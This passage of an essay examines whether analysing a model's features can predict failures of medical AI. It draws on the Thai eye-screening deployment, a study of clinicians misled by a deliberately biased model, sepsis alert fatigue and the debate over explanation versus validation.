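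D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply to the one trained model tested, not to its design or training method. The COVID-19 study had to use rebuilt versions of other groups' models, so its results show what that way of training tends to produce, not which features each published model used. Epic's second sepsis model needs separate tests at each hospital that tunes it, because tuning produces a different model.

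Passing one stress test is also a poor predictor of passing another. Among 100 copies of a language model, results on different tests were mostly only weakly correlated. Some of the variation between copies came from the random starting point of pretraining, so a product could rely on different shortcuts after its foundation model is updated, even if the supplier trained the new version on the same data.

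Developers can use this variation by training several copies of a model and releasing the one that relies least on known shortcuts, possibly without losing accuracy. Averaging the copies' scores is easier but less dependable, because some copies may do badly on new data.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen for diabetic eye disease and about 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and the results could take weeks. Google's tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

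Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the tool. Its developers had set it to reject low-quality photographs to avoid unreliable results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses saw no disease in the rejected images and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing the images.

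The tool also had to send every photograph over the internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten screenings in the first two hours.

The model read images well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme, analysed 7,651 patients and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Studying the features behind those readings would not have predicted the slow connections. The rejections were easier to foresee, because anyone could have run the quality check on a few hundred ordinary photographs from the clinics. Doing so would have required knowledge of the clinics and of a rule the developers wrote, but not of what the network had learned.

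Feature tests could have given some warning of a more recent failure in northern India. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a 2025 study of an eye-screening algorithm that had a sensitivity of 87% in validation. In public clinics its sensitivity was 60% to 80%, and its specificity was as low as 14%, which means that it flagged up to 86 of every 100 people without the disease. This was partly because the clinics' cameras, which work without pupil-widening drops, took poorer pictures than those used in validation. One relevant feature test would be to blur good photographs and check whether the scores rise.

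Chatbots can fail because of what users tell them. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in laboratory tests, but volunteers did worse with them than with a Google search because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts. Testing how a chatbot uses each symptom in a complete description would not show a developer which symptoms patients leave out.

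### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Even when someone knows that a model relies on the wrong feature, the person making the diagnosis needs that information in a form they can use. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations achieve this in a randomised study (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

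Each participant was to see two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw a heat map of the areas the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

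| What the clinician saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The accuracy figures with AI are the baseline plus the published changes. Biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered 2.3 of those points. The confidence interval for that gain runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study does not rule out that the heat maps helped. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without AI.

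Here clinicians still followed the model even though the maps correctly showed that it was relying on irrelevant areas. Many may not have known what to look for. Two-thirds of the participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

The study did not test a plain written warning, such as "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80". Such a warning might work better than a map, since only people who had both a warning and a concept test rejected the faulty dog classifier described earlier. The cases were also written exercises, whereas clinicians at a bedside have more information and more time pressure.

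Other studies agree that explanations add little to the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions, but adding a simple explanation did not increase the effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had influenced them, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way for a hospital to judge explanations.

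### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alerts may stop responding to all alerts, including correct ones. This alert fatigue can make an accurate model useless.

Mirugwe writes that staff at one large US health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The figure needs checking against its original source, because the same article presents AUROCs from the timing test by Kamran and colleagues as percentages of patients identified. Epic's first version was also a poor model, so the figure is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a sound one.

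A better model can still produce mostly false alerts when the disease is uncommon. Epic's second model, set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, gave roughly three to seven false alerts for each correct one. If staff responded to 13% of both the correct and the false alerts, they would act on about 8% of sepsis cases.

A rough calculation shows where a screening tool loses patients:

share of sick patients helped = share with usable data × sensitivity × share of correct alerts that staff act on

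If 80% of sick patients have usable data, the tool's sensitivity is 90%, and staff respond to half of its alerts, the tool helps 36% of sick patients. Raising sensitivity to 95% increases this to 38%, while raising the response rate to three-quarters increases it to 54%. Feature analysis helps to forecast sensitivity and the number of false alerts, but a hospital has to observe its staff to learn how they respond.

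The response to an alert can also be good. Mirugwe contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins that its developers designed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A prospective study at several hospitals linked TREWS to fewer sepsis deaths and faster antibiotics. Mirugwe attributes much of the difference to the clinicians' involvement, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

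### Should explanation or validation carry the weight?

Researchers disagree about how much predicting and preventing failures should depend on explaining models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in the Lancet Digital Health that current explanation methods offer false hope, because users cannot check whether the explanation of a single result is right and must rely on intuition. They therefore want a model's use to be justified by rigorous validation in many different populations, including evidence that it improves patients' health and does not harm disadvantaged groups. Others who favour validation add that doctors already prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons.

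In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that developers should have to use explanation tools before a model enters clinical use. Some shortcuts also hold at outside hospitals, so a model can pass external validation by relying on them. Explanation tools had exposed such shortcuts in their own models.

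The disagreement is about whether it matters that a model relies on the wrong features if its predictions are right wherever it is tested. Validation is enough if the tests cover all the conditions in which the model will be used. They seldom do, because a scanner upgrade or a pandemic can break a correlation that held at every test site. This also makes the comparison with drugs weak, since a new scanner does not change a drug's effect. But examining features is enough only if the search finds the ones that matter, and searches often miss shortcuts that researchers have planted to test them.

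The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. DeGrave and colleagues also call for better external validation. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can reveal a model's general behaviour and object mainly to using them for individual patients. Oakden-Rayner also led the study that split collapsed-lung cases by whether the patient had a drain, a validation test designed around a suspected feature.

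Cinà and colleagues argue that there is no need to choose between explanation and validation. They want every model to be thoroughly evaluated, and see explanation as a way to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They also say the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images. A doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a model to rely on a patient's glucose level, but a highlighted group of pixels has no fixed meaning.

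Evidence since 2025 supports Ghassemi and colleagues on explanations for individual patients. Only eight of the studies in the 2026 review, about 16%, had a low risk of bias. The maps did not measurably help the neurosurgeons. Google's silent trial in London showed that local validation can catch a wrong threshold even when no one knows which feature caused it.

Work from the same period by Dawood, Salaudeen, Gu and their colleagues supports DeGrave and colleagues' worry about accuracy figures. It showed that good figures can hide a model's reliance on the wrong features or its poor performance for some groups of patients. Most of this evidence came from splitting the test data or changing the input, not from explanation tools. The findings therefore support testing features before release, but give little reason to show doctors heat maps.

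### Explaining, warning and forecasting

The claim that feature analysis "predicts" failures can mean that it can explain a failure afterwards, show in advance that one is possible, or forecast how large it will be. The evidence for these three abilities differs greatly.

Explanations of failures after they happen have the most support. The best ones include a repair that works. For example, researchers restored the performance of a model for blocked kidneys in infants by correcting for changes in the data. Other explanations do not identify the feature responsible. The timing test on Epic's first sepsis model could not prove that antibiotic orders were responsible, and the Scottish researchers traced the jump in recalls only to a software upgrade.

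Several studies support warnings based on the features a model relies on, including one that tested how surgical ink affected a melanoma detector and one whose readable rules revealed the asthma problem before any hospital used the pneumonia model. But a warning based on one model may be wrong for another. Research models relied on chest drains, but Fujifilm's product showed no sign of doing so. Nobody has counted how many such warnings prove false, and studies that find no shortcut may be less likely to be published.

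Forecasts of how large a failure will be have the least support. The methods of El-Hay and colleagues and of Ong Ly and colleagues often estimated AUROC closely, but neither requires knowing which features the model uses, and both teams worked with existing data. There seems to be no published case in which someone measured a product's reliance on a feature, recorded a forecast of the product's accuracy at a new hospital, and then checked the forecast against the results.
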